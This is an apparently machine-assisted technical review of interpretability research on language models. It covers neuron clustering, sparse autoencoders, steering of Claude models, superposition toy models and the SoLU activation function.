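| 0.5% of units set to zero | 5.3 | 1.0 |
| 1% set to zero | 7.6 | 1.7 |
| 5% set to zero | 15.2 | 12.7 |
| 1% set to an average value | 7.9 | 5.8 |

Removing the chosen 5% of units does the most damage, but the last column shows that removing any 5% does nearly as much, so this is not the strongest result. The effect also varied widely between models. With 1% of units set to zero, Gemma 3 4B lost 20.9 points and a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model lost 0.8.

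These ablations used new sentences of the same type, so they don't test whether units for one kind of agreement are necessary for another. The evidence for an agreement group comes from the overlap, and the researchers say it needs further causal tests.

### Groups found by clustering

In both of these studies, people decided in advance which tasks belonged together. A clustering algorithm can instead group units by their activity, leaving people to interpret the groups afterwards. But the algorithm will return groups whether or not the units naturally form them. For example, it will divide people by height into five groups, or ten narrower ones, even though there are no gaps in height between the groups.

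Yu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Decoupled Function Modules in Large Language Models*, clustered the MLP neurons of Qwen2.5 models with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters. They recorded each neuron's average activity on 7,000 texts from seven categories, such as coding, translation and writing, and rescaled it so that neurons were comparable. The algorithm divides neurons and texts into K modules at the same time. It moves one neuron or text after another to the module that most improves

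score = average activation inside the modules × balance

balance = K / (1/n₁ + 1/n₂ + … + 1/nₖ)

where each n is the number of neurons in a module multiplied by the number of texts in it. The balance term prevents the algorithm from making one huge module and several tiny ones. Suppose we divide 100 neurons and 100 texts into two modules. If each module gets 50 of both, the balance is 2,500. If one gets 90 of both and the other gets 10, it is about 198. The method therefore strongly prefers modules of similar size, whether or not the model's own groups are similar in size.

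The algorithm also puts every neuron in exactly one module, a simplification the researchers chose to capture each neuron's main function. The method therefore assumes that modules share no neurons, whereas Han and colleagues measured how much sharing there was.

Even so, the activity has structure. With ten modules in the 7-billion-parameter model, the average activation inside the modules was 0.70. If the activations were independent random noise, choosing the best of ten groups of 700 texts for each neuron would give an average of about 0.06. A simple classifier given only each module's average activity identified the category of 75% of 1,400 held-out texts, compared with 14% for guessing. K-means, an ordinary clustering method, reached 71%.

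Many neurons do become more active together on similar texts, but this doesn't mean that each module corresponds to an ability. When the researchers asked for five modules, another language model described one as "short, direct queries" and another as non-English content. Both descriptions concern the form of a prompt more than the skill needed to answer it. When Yu and colleagues increased the number of modules from 10 to 20, a programming module split into more specialised ones, which they describe as a hierarchy of functions. But asking for more clusters would produce finer divisions in most data. They evaluated the modules using activity and classification, without ablations, so we don't know whether switching off the programming module would harm programming more than writing.

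### Are skills distributed across the weights?

Bhandari, Chen and Gao (2025), in *Unraveling the cognitive patterns of Large Language Models through module communities*, reached a different conclusion at a much coarser scale. Their "modules" are whole weight matrices in three models with about 7 billion parameters: Llama, Llama-Chat and Vicuna. They used 174 sets of multiple-choice questions and had ChatGPT 3.5 list the skills needed for up to 100 questions from each. For each set, they pruned the model, removing the weights that seemed least important, and recorded what share of every matrix remained. They then combined the two:

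link between a skill and a matrix = sum over all question sets of (number of questions that need the skill) × (importance of the matrix for that set)

A clustering algorithm grouped skills with similar links, and did the same for matrices. The groups of skills did not match standard categories such as memory, language and social cognition, but the groups of matrices had different mixtures of skills.

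The researchers then fine-tuned only the matrices linked to a set of skills. This changed the weights more than the alternatives did, but gave no clear gain in accuracy over fine-tuning the same number of random matrices. Fine-tuning all the matrices worked best. Bhandari and colleagues conclude that skills in these models are distributed and only weakly localised. They call the skills "more rigidly localized" in one sentence of their discussion, but this contradicts their results and the rest of the paper.

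Neurons could still form groups even if this conclusion is correct. A single MLP matrix contains the weights of thousands of neurons, and Han and colleagues found neurons for all four domains in the same layers. A method that treats each matrix as one item can't tell these neurons apart. The links between skills and matrices are also indirect. If ChatGPT lists "reasoning" and "working memory" for nearly the same questions, the two skills will have nearly the same links, whatever happens inside the model.

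Another limitation of fine-tuning is that it shows where a change can improve the model, which may not be where the model already has the skill. Hase and colleagues found a similar limitation for editing facts.

### What makes a cluster convincing?

Han and colleagues clustered their 46 tasks by neuron overlap alone. They set the number of clusters to four but didn't give the algorithm the tasks' four domains, so agreement between the clusters and the domains makes the result more convincing. The adjusted Rand index between the two was 0.78, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what we'd expect by chance.

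The clusters might still reflect similar wording, since the physical tasks mention objects and the social tasks mention people, so the researchers also clustered the tasks by prompt similarity. The best of four similarity measures, which used a network trained to judge whether sentences have similar meanings, gave an index of 0.39. Belonging to the same domain also predicted neuron overlap after they accounted for prompt similarity, although the effect was smallest with that same measure.

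Layout may still contribute. Seven of the nine physical tasks present two solved examples before the question, while only some tasks in the other domains do. Measures of meaning may not capture everything this layout changes inside a model.

Evidence for the groups is also stronger if they reappear in separately trained models. When the researchers ranked all pairs of tasks by neuron overlap, the rankings from different models had an average correlation of 0.70. Together with the ablations, this makes the evidence for the four domains considerably stronger than that for any particular set of modules in Qwen2.5.

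### Neurons in a group need not be neighbours

The word "module" suggests a region, but neurons in an MLP block have no meaningful neighbours. If neuron i has activation aᵢ, and bᵢ is the row of weights that it adds to the residual stream, the block's output is

MLP(x) = a₁b₁ + a₂b₂ + a₃b₃ + …

The order of the terms in a sum makes no difference, which is why shuffling the neurons along with their weights leaves the model unchanged. In matrix form, for any reordering P,

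g(xAP)P⁻¹B = g(xA)B

Unlike a rotation, a reordering doesn't mix neurons together, so applying it before or after the nonlinearity g gives the same result. Individual neurons can therefore be meaningful even though their order is arbitrary. The same is true of channels in a GAN, so although unit 365 of the church generator draws trees, we can't infer from this what unit 366 does.

Yu and colleagues report a "spatial arrangement" in which modules for programming, mathematics and science lie close together. This refers to their positions in a two-dimensional plot of the neurons, not in the network itself.

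Layers run in a fixed order, so a unit's layer is a real location. In the 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5, neurons in the module for direct queries were most common in layers 1 and 2, and those in the module for algorithmic programming were most common in layer 23. Kryvosheieva and colleagues found units for subject-verb agreement mostly in the final layers and units for quantifiers mostly in the first. But layers separate abilities only roughly. Of the four domains in the six larger models, only language stood out by layer, because it also had many neurons in the early layers.

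In a mixture-of-experts model, the expert that a neuron belongs to is also a real location, because for each token the model runs either all of an expert's neurons or none. Connections could also define a location, if the neurons in a group mainly affected one another. None of these four studies used the connections between neurons to define its groups. Bhandari and colleagues draw a network of matrices, but its links represent similar skills, not the flow of information between matrices.

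## What do studies of very large models show?

Han and colleagues tested neurons in models of up to 123 billion parameters, but Anthropic's studies of its commercial Claude models mostly concern directions rather than individual neurons.

Neuron results for these models are scarce partly because of what researchers chose to study, for practical as well as theoretical reasons. People outside Anthropic can't record a Claude model's activations, and Anthropic's interpretability researchers start from the superposition hypothesis, so they look for directions. The residual stream also has fewer coordinates than an MLP block has neurons, so analysing it takes less compute. And if several layers each compute part of a feature, the parts add up in the residual stream, whereas someone studying neurons would have to find them layer by layer.

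### How a sparse autoencoder works

Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, used the following version of the sparse autoencoder (SAE) to learn a dictionary of directions.

The encoder comes first. It compares the activations x with a pattern eᵢ for each entry in the dictionary, adds an offset cᵢ, and replaces negative results with zero:

fᵢ = max(0, eᵢ·x + cᵢ)

The decoder then tries to rebuild the activations. Each entry has a direction dᵢ, and the decoder adds up the directions of the active entries, along with a fixed offset b:

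x̂ = b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + f₃d₃ + …

Training adjusts all of these patterns, directions and offsets to minimise

loss = average of [ ‖x − x̂‖² + λ(f₁‖d₁‖ + f₂‖d₂‖ + f₃‖d₃‖ + …) ]

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second penalises every active entry, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Multiplying each fᵢ by the length of its direction prevents training from reducing the penalty merely by making the f's tiny and the directions very long.

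A small example shows how the penalty leads to sparsity. Suppose x is (3, 4), b is zero, and the dictionary has three entries with directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). The SAE can rebuild x exactly from the first two entries, with activations of 3 and 4 and a penalty of 7λ, or from the third entry alone, with an activation of 5 and a penalty of 5λ. The loss is lower with the single entry. The dictionary also has three directions in a two-dimensional space, as the superposition hypothesis requires.

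Nobody specifies which concepts the SAE should learn. After training, a person or another language model reads the texts that activate an entry and writes a description of it. Researchers usually call the entries "features", but an entry may not match anything that people would recognise.

### From 512 neurons to 34 million entries

Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, applied this method to a one-layer language model with 512 MLP neurons. They trained SAEs on 8 billion samples of the neurons' activations, with dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 entries, and studied one with 4,096 entries in detail. Some entries matched DNA sequences, legal language or Hebrew text. According to Anthropic's summary of the work, a person who rated the interpretability of entries and neurons without knowing which were which gave the entries much higher scores.

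The earlier model was far too small to show whether the method would work on a commercial one, so Templeton and colleagues tried it on Claude 3 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in March 2024. Anthropic has not published the model's size. The researchers trained three sparse autoencoders (SAEs) on the residual stream halfway through the model.

| Entries in the dictionary | Entries never active in 10 million tokens | Entries for San Francisco |
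|---|---|---|
| 1,048,576 | about 2% | 1 |
| 4,194,304 | about 35% | 2 |
| 33,554,432 | about 65% | 11 |

On average, fewer than 300 entries were active at each token, even with the largest dictionary, which had about 12 million working entries.

One of these entries responds to the Golden Gate Bridge. It was the most active entry, on average, for the opening sentence of the bridge's Wikipedia article in several languages. It also responds to pictures of the bridge, although the researchers trained the SAE only on text. Another entry is active on the names of functions that add numbers in computer code, including functions that add only by calling another function, so it isn't just detecting a plus sign.

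To check whether entries matched their descriptions, the researchers asked Claude 3 Opus to rate about 1,000 examples for each of four entries. The strongest activations all fitted the descriptions well, while weaker ones were less specific. The researchers had chosen these four entries for their simple meanings, so the results don't show how well a typical entry matches its description. They also found it difficult to measure how often an entry stays inactive when its concept is present.

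### Could each entry be a neuron?

The residual stream contains the output of every earlier MLP block, so a dictionary entry could be a copy of one neuron. Templeton and colleagues took a random sample of entries from the smallest dictionary and correlated each with every neuron in all the earlier layers. For 82% of them, no neuron had a correlation above 0.3. The entries also did not correlate strongly with any single coordinate of the residual stream.

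The researchers inspected 50 random neurons and 50 random entries by hand. The neurons typically responded to several unrelated contexts and seemed much harder to interpret than the entries. In a larger test, Claude 3 Opus wrote explanations for 100 neurons and 100 entries, then used the explanations to predict activations on new text. On average, its predictions were significantly better for the entries.

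This is good evidence against one neuron per concept in Claude 3 Sonnet, but it doesn't rule out small groups of neurons. Suppose an entry's activation is the sum of 20 neurons that vary independently and by the same amount. Each neuron's correlation with the entry is then 1/√20, or about 0.22, which is below 0.3. Bau and colleagues needed sets of units to remove trees from pictures of churches, and Claude could have similar sets that this test wouldn't detect.

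### Steering Claude 3 Sonnet

Templeton and colleagues also forced entries to fixed values while the model ran. When they set the Golden Gate Bridge entry to ten times its usual maximum, the model described itself as the bridge. When they set the addition entry to five times its maximum, the model wrote that a function for multiplying 1 by 2 would return 3 because the function adds its inputs.

Setting an entry for errors in code to three times its maximum made the model invent an error message for correct code. Setting it to minus five times its maximum made the model ignore a real bug and give the result that the corrected code would have produced.

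These experiments resemble inserting doors into pictures of churches, and they show that the directions can control the model's output. But the door units were set to levels typical of real doors, whereas the entries here were set several times higher than any level the researchers had recorded. A strong effect at ten times the maximum doesn't show how much an entry matters at its normal level. Setting an entry to a negative value adds a push in the opposite direction, so it isn't an ablation.

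The researchers did run true ablations on a few prompts. In one, the model completed a sentence about how John feels after he says that he wants to be alone. They set each active entry to zero, one at a time, and measured how this changed the likelihood of "sad" relative to "happy". The two entries with the largest effects were for wanting to be alone and for sadness. Some of the most active entries, such as one for the phrase "want to be", were less useful for explaining the answer. An entry's activity is therefore an unreliable guide to its influence, just as a good match was in the GAN experiments.

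The researchers also built directions with a simpler method, subtracting the activations for a few examples without a concept from those for a few examples with it. Steering with these directions usually didn't change the model's behaviour as expected, even where steering with SAE entries did. They noted that more examples might have produced better directions.

### Neighbouring directions and missing concepts

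Entries with similar directions often have related meanings. The nearest neighbours of the Golden Gate Bridge entry include Alcatraz and the Presidio, both in San Francisco. Lake Tahoe and Yosemite are further away, followed by tourist attractions in other parts of the world, such as the Isle of Skye.

Related concepts form groups in Claude 3 Sonnet, but these are groups of directions, unlike the groups of neurons that Han and colleagues found. Templeton and colleagues measured the angles between directions, which don't change when the whole space is rotated. Two directions can therefore be close together whether they depend on the same few units or on all of them.

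The dictionaries were also incomplete. Claude 3 Sonnet could list all the London boroughs, but the researchers found entries for only about 60% of them in the largest dictionary. Common concepts were much more likely to have an entry than rare ones. For animals, foods, cities and chemical elements, a concept had about an even chance of having its own entry when its frequency in the text was slightly below one divided by the number of working entries. By this rule, a dictionary would need about a billion working entries to have an even chance of including a concept that appears once in a billion tokens.

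The model may still hold information that has no entry of its own. The researchers give the example of New York City, which the model could represent by combining an entry for large cities that aren't capitals with one for places in New York state. They thought it quite likely that there were orders of magnitude more entries to find, and that finding them all by the same method would take more computing power than it took to train Claude 3 Sonnet.

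### What an SAE can get wrong

The SAEs explained at least 65% of the variance in the activations, so as much as 35% could be missing. Part of this error comes from the penalty on active entries. In the example with the activations (3, 4), an exact reconstruction needs an activation of 5 for the third entry. But if λ is 1, the loss is lowest at 4.5, because lowering the activation from 5 to 4.5 reduces the penalty more than it increases the reconstruction error.

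A second problem is that the number of entries for a concept depends on how large a dictionary the researchers chose. For Claude 3 Sonnet, the San Francisco entry in the smallest dictionary became eleven more specific entries in the largest. Researchers call this feature splitting. The number of channels in a GAN's layer, by contrast, was fixed before anyone studied it.

Splitting can also cause feature absorption, in which a specific entry takes over some of the cases that a more general one should cover. Suppose that, of the three directions in the earlier example, (1, 0) represents San Francisco, (0, 1) represents bridges, and (0.6, 0.8) represents the Golden Gate Bridge. For a text about the Golden Gate Bridge, the loss favours using the third entry alone, so the San Francisco entry stays at zero even though the bridge is in San Francisco. Ablating the San Francisco entry would not affect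 such cases, so a researcher could underestimate how much the model uses the concept.

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) lists absorption, splitting, duplicate entries and instability between training runs among the challenges for SAEs. If retraining an SAE from a new random start gives different entries, some of them may reflect the SAE more than the model. But Bricken and colleagues found many similar entries in different models, and took this as a sign that the entries aren't just products of one SAE.

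There is also no direct measure of success. The loss rewards accurate reconstruction and few active entries, but researchers want directions that the model itself uses. Templeton and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know how to choose or recognise the best balance between accuracy and sparsity.

### The coffee entry that responds to coffins

Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026), in *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*, tested how well these results hold in a different model. They used Llama 3.1 8B and public SAEs, one for each of the model's 32 layers, each with 32,768 entries.

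Researchers reproduced the basic findings. One entry in layer 18 responds to coffee in English, German and Japanese. Strengthening it changed the model's continuation of "My favorite drink is" from a margarita to coffee. Entries for sadness and for hypothetical statements also behaved as their descriptions suggested.

Other entries did not match their descriptions. An entry in layer 29 is described as "references to coffee", but it responds to the letters "coff", so it is also active on "coffin". When the researchers suppressed it in a sentence about a funeral, the model wrote about a casket instead of a coffin, so the steering worked even though the description was wrong. An entry for Morocco responded to "morsel" and "morals". An entry for climate change was active on about 97% of all tokens, so it can hardly be specific to climate change.

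The descriptions were also poor at distinguishing similar entries. Ronge and colleagues took five coffee-related entries from layer 18 and chose ten words or phrases to fit each description. If the descriptions were accurate, each list should have activated its own entry more strongly than the other four. This happened for only two of the five lists.

Some entries had unexpected effects at particular strengths. A tennis entry changed the model's favourite sport from baseball to soccer at a strength of 1, and to tennis only at a strength of 2. An entry about coffee and health produced coffee at a strength of 5, but hot tea at 6 and 8, where the grammar also began to break down.

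The researchers say they lacked the resources for a representative test, so we can't estimate from these examples how common such failures are. The model is also small, and the largest dictionary for Claude 3 Sonnet has 1,024 times as many entries as each dictionary used here. A larger dictionary might separate coffee from coffins, but it might also contain more near-duplicates. The results still show that neither an entry's description nor one successful steering experiment is enough to establish what the entry represents.

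### A small part of the activations with a large effect

Anthropic's researchers used a different method in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (July 2026). They looked in Claude Sonnet 4.5 for something like the global workspace described in neuroscience, a small shared store of information that many processes in the brain can use. They repeated the main tests on Haiku 4.5 and Opus 4.5. Anthropic has not published the sizes of these models.

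The method finds a direction for each token in the model's vocabulary. If h is the residual stream at one layer, and h_final is the residual stream after the last layer at the same or a later position, the researchers calculate

J = average of ∂h_final / ∂h

over many positions and 1,000 prompts. This matrix describes how a small change in h affects the end of the computation on average. Multiplying it by the matrix that converts the residual stream into token scores gives one direction per token. Pushing the activations along the "soccer" direction makes the model more likely, on average, to say "soccer" now or later.

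In one test, the researchers asked the model to think of a sport and then name it. The model would have answered "Soccer", but when they swapped the amounts of the "soccer" and "rugby" directions in its activations, it answered "Rugby".

They then tested whether a concept influences what the model says mainly through these directions. For each concept, they recorded the activations for a prompt such as "Tell me about" followed by the concept's name, and subtracted the average for 100 other concepts. They split the result into a combination of up to 16 token directions and a remainder. The combination contained only 6% to 7% of the variance.

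The researchers scaled the two parts to equal strength and used each to replace one concept with another. The token-direction part put the new concept among the model's five most likely answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% for the other part. This 5% disappeared when they prevented the other part from changing the relevant token directions in later layers.

Because both parts were scaled to equal strength, the test doesn't show how much each contributes normally. The directions were also chosen for their effect on words, so finding such an effect is unsurprising. The ablations are more informative, because they test abilities that the researchers didn't use to choose the directions. Removing the ten strongest token directions at each position, over a wide range of layers, reduced accuracy on two-step reasoning questions to almost zero. The model could still classify the sentiment of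 a text and answer multiple-choice questions about as well as before.

Some of the content in these models appears to be concentrated. At a typical position in the middle layers, about 25 token directions were active at once, and they never accounted for more than 10% of the variance in the activations. The number of active concepts may be smaller, because several directions can represent one concept. When the input was only the word "shark", directions for "whale", "fish", "submarine" and "ocean" were active too.

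The workspace's content is spread across many units and layers. There are more token directions than coordinates in the residual stream, and in the middle layers these directions together span most of its dimensions. The workspace extends from about 38% to about 92% of the way through the model.

The result also makes the reconstruction error of SAEs more worrying. If less than a tenth of the variance can determine a model's output, the part that an SAE fails to reconstruct could be important even if it is small.

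### Does a sparse entry count as localised?

The features in a sparse autoencoder (SAE) can be localised by token position. For example, the Golden Gate Bridge feature is most active at tokens that refer to the bridge, just as a tree unit in a GAN is active where the image contains trees.

The "sparse" in "sparse autoencoder" refers to how few entries are active at once, not how many units each entry uses. An entry with equal weights on thousands of units can be just as sparse, in this sense, as an entry that uses only one.

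If we rotate all of a network's activations, and rotate the patterns and directions of its sparse autoencoder (SAE) in the same way, the SAE's reconstruction error and its penalty for active entries stay the same. An SAE could therefore work equally well on a network with a separate unit for every concept and on a rotated copy that spreads every concept over all the units, so its success isn't evidence for either kind of organisation.

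The GAN finding was about sets of 20 of the network's own channels. To test for the same kind of localisation in Claude 3 Sonnet, researchers could ablate the 20 neurons that contribute most to an SAE entry. If this removed most of the entry's activity and its effect on the output, while leaving other concepts intact, the entry's concept would be localised in the GAN sense. Templeton and colleagues compared each entry with neurons one at a time, so their results don't show whether this would happen.

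The findings from studies of very large models are closer to the directions that Shen and colleagues and Härkönen and colleagues found in GANs. Those GAN studies also did not establish how many channels were involved.

### Which models have researchers tested?

Researchers have altered neurons in at least four models with 70 billion parameters or more. Han and colleagues ablated neurons in Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen2.5 72B and Mistral Large, and Gao and colleagues changed the activations of hallucination neurons in Llama 3.3 70B. Ait Hou and Hwa compared MLP activations in Llama 2 70B, but they report ablations only in models of up to 13 billion parameters. Mistral Large, the largest of these models, is about one-eighth the size of a model with a trillion parameters.

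| Study | Largest model tested | Parameters | Unit of analysis | Type of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bricken and colleagues | One-layer transformer | 512 MLP neurons | SAE entries | Matching, steering |
| Dai and colleagues | BERT-base | 110 million | Neurons | Ablation, editing |
| de Varda and colleagues | Llama 3.2 | 3 billion | Residual-stream coordinates | Matching, rotation |
| Cavus and colleagues | Gemma 3, MedGemma | 4 billion | Neurons | Prediction, ablation |
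| Meng and colleagues | GPT-J | 6 billion | MLP matrices | Causal tracing, editing |
| Hase and colleagues | GPT-J | 6 billion | MLP layers | Causal tracing, editing |
| *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* | Pythia | 6.9 billion | Neurons | Matching, ablation |
| Niu and colleagues | Llama 2 | 7 billion | MLP matrices | Editing |
| Yu and colleagues | Qwen2.5 | 7 billion | Groups of neurons | Clustering |
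| Kryvosheieva and colleagues | Not named here | 7.2 billion | Residual-stream coordinates | Overlap, ablation |
| Ronge and colleagues | Llama 3.1 | 8 billion | SAE entries | Matching, steering |
| Arora and colleagues | Gemma 2 | 9 billion | Neurons | Ablation, steering |
| Ji and colleagues | Mixtral 8x7B | about 47 billion | Rows and columns of weight matrices | Ablation |
| Ait Hou and Hwa | Llama 2 | 70 billion | MLP activations | Similarity, with ablation in smaller models |
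| Gao and colleagues | Llama 3.3 | 70 billion | Neurons | Prediction, scaling of activations |
| Han and colleagues | Mistral Large | 123 billion | Neurons | Overlap, ablation |
| Templeton and colleagues | Claude 3 Sonnet | Not published | SAE entries | Matching, steering, some ablation |
| *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* | Claude 4.5 models, Opus 4.6 | Not published | Token directions | Swapping, ablation |

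## Why might language models differ from GANs, and can training change it?

Researchers could control objects in GANs with sets of 20 channels, but in the largest language models they mostly find concepts as directions across many units. Superposition could explain this, because a language model may have far more features to represent than it has units. Elhage and colleagues tested whether networks store features in superposition by training networks small enough to inspect completely.

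### Five features in two dimensions

Their toy network takes a list of n features, x, compresses it into m numbers, h, and tries to rebuild the list:

h = Wx

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

Each column of W is the direction in which the network stores one feature. Multiplying h by Wᵀ measures how far h points along each of these directions, b adds an offset to each result, and ReLU replaces negative results with zero. Each artificial feature is zero with a fixed probability and otherwise a random number between 0 and 1. Training minimises the squared error, weighting more important features more heavily.

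With two hidden numbers to represent five features, the network stored more of the features when they were active less often. When all five were always active, it stored the two most important ones at right angles and ignored the rest. When each feature was zero 80% of the time, it stored four of them as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five, with their directions forming a pentagon.

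Neighbouring directions in a regular pentagon are 72 degrees apart. If the directions have length 1, the overlap between two of them is the cosine of the angle, so each direction has an overlap of 0.31 with its two neighbours and −0.81 with the other two. Suppose that only the first feature is active, with a value of 1, and that the offsets are zero. Before the ReLU, the five outputs are

1, 0.31, −0.81, −0.81, 0.31

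The ReLU removes the two negative values, leaving two false readings of 0.31 and a total squared error of 0.19. If the network had stored only two features and ignored three, the error would be 0 for the stored features and 1 for the others, or 0.6 on average, so the pentagon is better. Without the ReLU, the pentagon's error would be 1.5, much worse than ignoring three features. Elhage and colleagues note that a purely linear network never gains by storing more features than it has dimensions.

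A negative offset can also remove the false readings. If each direction has a squared length of 1.45 and the offset is −0.45, a feature with a value of 1 is read as 1 and all the others as 0. But a feature with a value of 0.5 is read as only 0.28. The trained networks used a slight negative offset, which reduces the false readings without distorting weak features as much.

The pentagon is less accurate when two features are active at once. If the first and third both have a value of 1 and the offsets are again zero, the network returns 0.19 for each of them and 0.62 for the second feature, which is absent.

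### Why rare features can share

These collisions matter less if they are rare. If each of the five features is active 1% of the time, independently of the others, then when one is active there is a 4% chance that at least one other is too. If each is active half the time, the chance is 94%.

We can calculate where the balance tips in a smaller case that Elhage and colleagues also studied, with two features and one hidden number. The network can store both features as h = x₁ − x₂, so that a positive h means the first and a negative h means the second. This works perfectly unless both are active, when they partly cancel out. Alternatively, the network can store only the first feature and always guess the average value of the second. If the features are equally important and each is active with probability p, the average squared errors are

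sharing: p²/3

storing one feature: p/3 − p²/4

Sharing has about 1% of the error of storing one feature at p = 0.01, but four times the error at p = 1. The errors are equal at p = 4/7, so in this example sharing is better when features are active less than about 57% of the time. In the trained networks, the switch between the two strategies was sharp and also depended on how important the second feature was.

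A real layer has much more room than these examples. A space with m dimensions fits at most m directions at right angles to one another, but the number that can be nearly at right angles grows exponentially with m. A wide layer can therefore store many extra features with little interference between any two.

### When neurons share features

The first toy network has no special axes, because rotating the pentagon leaves the outputs unchanged. To study neurons, Elhage and colleagues added a ReLU to the hidden layer as well, and features began to line up with individual neurons. With ten features and five neurons, each neuron represented one feature when the features were common. As the features became rarer, more neurons represented several. Some networks had both kinds of neuron in one layer.

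The researchers also trained a network with 40 neurons to calculate the absolute values of 100 features, instead of just storing its input. The obvious method needs two neurons per feature, one for positive values and one for negative, so 40 neurons could handle only 20 features. When the features were rare enough, the network handled more features than it had neurons, with some errors.

In this network, the neurons for the most important features tended to have a single meaning. Many of the others had one main feature with a large weight and a few more with smaller weights. Such a neuron seems to have a single meaning, like the "sofa" unit in the living-room generator, if we examine only the inputs that activate it most strongly.

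Text contains many rare features for a language model to store. Elhage and colleagues note that language models have information about people with modest public profiles, including some of the researchers, who presumably appear in fewer than one in a million tokens. They also report that neurons in the first MLP layer are often extremely polysemantic. If that layer has to distinguish "die" in English from "die" in German, Dutch or Afrikaans, and do the same for thousands of other tokens, each of those features will be very rare.

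The theory doesn't clearly predict that each channel in a kitchen generator will represent only one feature, even though the generator has fewer things to represent than a language model and 512 channels in a layer to represent them with. An oven fills only a small part of a picture and seldom occupies the same position as a window, so one channel could represent both with few conflicts. In the toy networks, features that never occurred together were the most likely to interfere with each other. Whether a kitchen generator needs to share channels depends on how many features it represents, which the dissection studies didn't measure. Most units in the living-room generator had no description that people agreed on, so some of them may well have represented more than one feature.

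### Too many differences at once

The GANs and language models in these studies differ in at least five ways that could affect how features correspond to units. The table gives the closest comparison for each difference.

| Difference | Closest comparison | What else changes |
|---|---|---|
| Convolution, or attention with a residual stream | Rotation tests on vision networks (Khosla and colleagues) and language models (de Varda and colleagues) | Data, training task, type of unit |
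| One type of scene, or text from the web | Removing windows in five GANs (Bau and colleagues) | Little, but each GAN draws only one type of scene |
| Pixels, or tokens | The same two rotation studies | Architecture, training task, type of unit |
| Adversarial training, or next-token prediction | Object units in a scene classifier and in GANs (Bau and colleagues) | Architecture, and whether the picture is the input or the output |
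| Size | Probing seven Pythia models (*Finding Neurons in a Haystack*) | Little, but all seven are language models |

Adversarial training is the easiest possible requirement to rule out, because the scene classifier had units for whole objects and was trained without a discriminator. The details of adversarial training still matter, since a change to Progressive GAN's discriminator gave the generator units that matched a wider range of things.

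A shortage of units doesn't seem to fully explain the difference either. Progressive GAN's generator is smaller than even the smallest Pythia model, which has 70 million parameters. The one-layer language model that Bricken and colleagues studied had 512 MLP neurons, as many as the GAN layers have channels, and its neurons were still much harder to interpret than directions from a sparse autoencoder. In the theory, superposition depends on the number of units relative to the number of features, and a larger model may also learn more features. Elhage and colleagues leave open whether superposition would disappear in a large enough model, stay at the same level or increase.

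We know less about the effect of architecture. De Varda and colleagues included Mamba, which doesn't use attention, and its coordinates had a small advantage over random directions, as the transformers' did. So the advantage doesn't require attention, but we can't infer from this what convolution would do.

The choice of unit can make a large difference even within one model. Arora and colleagues found much smaller circuits when they used neurons instead of the MLP block's output. Comparing a GAN's channels with a language model's residual coordinates could therefore make the two networks look more different than they are.

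The range of subjects in the training data is probably the most important factor that researchers haven't tested separately. Windows were easier to remove in some of the five GANs than in others, so the data matters. To test the range itself, researchers could train the same generator once on kitchens and once on hundreds of types of scene, then rotate the channels of both. For text, they could compare a small language model trained only on recipes with an identical model trained on the web. If the recipe model's neurons were much cleaner, the difference could not come from attention, tokens or next-token prediction.

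### Polysemantic neurons do not prove superposition

A neuron can respond to unrelated features even when the layer has enough room for all of them. Suppose that a layer has two neurons and represents two features, f₁ and f₂, like this:

neuron 1 = (f₁ + f₂)/√2

neuron 2 = (f₁ − f₂)/√2

Both neurons are polysemantic, but there are only two features in two dimensions, and they don't interfere. Rotating the axes by 45 degrees gives each feature its own axis. Chaudhari, Nuer and Thorstenson (2025) make the same distinction in *Sparsity and Superposition in Mixture of Experts*, between features that are at right angles to each other and features that line up with neurons.

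If a layer uses superposition, it has more features than axes, so no rotation can separate them all. We could in principle test for superposition this way, but we would need to know all the layer's features. De Varda and colleagues fitted a single rotation to all their tasks, but it covered too few features to distinguish superposition from a simple rotation.

Another possible explanation is that a neuron represents a single concept that the person looking at it doesn't recognise. Someone who had never heard of prime numbers might conclude that a neuron that responds to 7, 13 and 29 was polysemantic. The network might also represent some features nonlinearly, so that no direction would match them. And even when a tidy solution exists, training doesn't always find it.

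The best evidence for superposition in real language models comes from the early layers. One example is the three "social security" neurons in *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*. There are far more possible phrases than neurons, so a rotation couldn't give each phrase its own neuron. The evidence is less direct in later layers, where features are more abstract and harder to list.

The cause also affects what a remedy would require. If the features are only rotated relative to the neurons, a new design could align them without losing any. But if the layer relies on superposition, giving each feature its own neuron would require adding neurons or dropping features.

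### An activation function that favours single neurons

Superposition is easy to remove from toy models. Elhage and colleagues did it by adding a penalty on the hidden activations, λ‖h‖₁, although the network then made larger errors. They also briefly tried "adversarial training", which here means training on inputs altered to cause mistakes, not training against a discriminator as in a GAN. This reduced superposition, but eliminating it took alterations 80% as large as the input.

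In 2022, Anthropic researchers tried to improve the neurons of full language models by changing the nonlinearity in their MLP blocks. They replaced the usual function with a softmax linear unit, or SoLU:

SoLU(x) = x × softmax(x)

The softmax gives each neuron a share that depends on how its value compares with the others, and the shares add up to 1. If four neurons have values of (4, 0, 0, 0), SoLU returns about (3.8, 0, 0, 0). If they have values of (2, 2, 2, 2), it returns (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5). Both input vectors have length 4, but the one on a single neuron keeps about 95% of its length and the one spread over four neurons keeps 25%. SoLU therefore favours putting an important feature on one neuron.

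The researchers compared SoLU models with ordinary models at five sizes, from one layer to 64 layers and 50 billion parameters. They took 60 neurons from each model and, without knowing which type of model a neuron came from, looked at about 20 passages in which it was highly active. They could quickly find a clear explanation for 35% of the neurons in the ordinary models and 60% of those in the SoLU models.

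Models with SoLU alone performed only about as well as ordinary models 30% to 50% smaller. Adding a normalisation step after SoLU, which rescales the activations of the whole layer, removed nearly all of this loss. But it may also have brought back some of the superposition, because when no neuron is strongly active, the rescaling can enlarge the small, spread-out activations that SoLU has reduced. The researchers suspected that some features had become easier to read while others were now better hidden.

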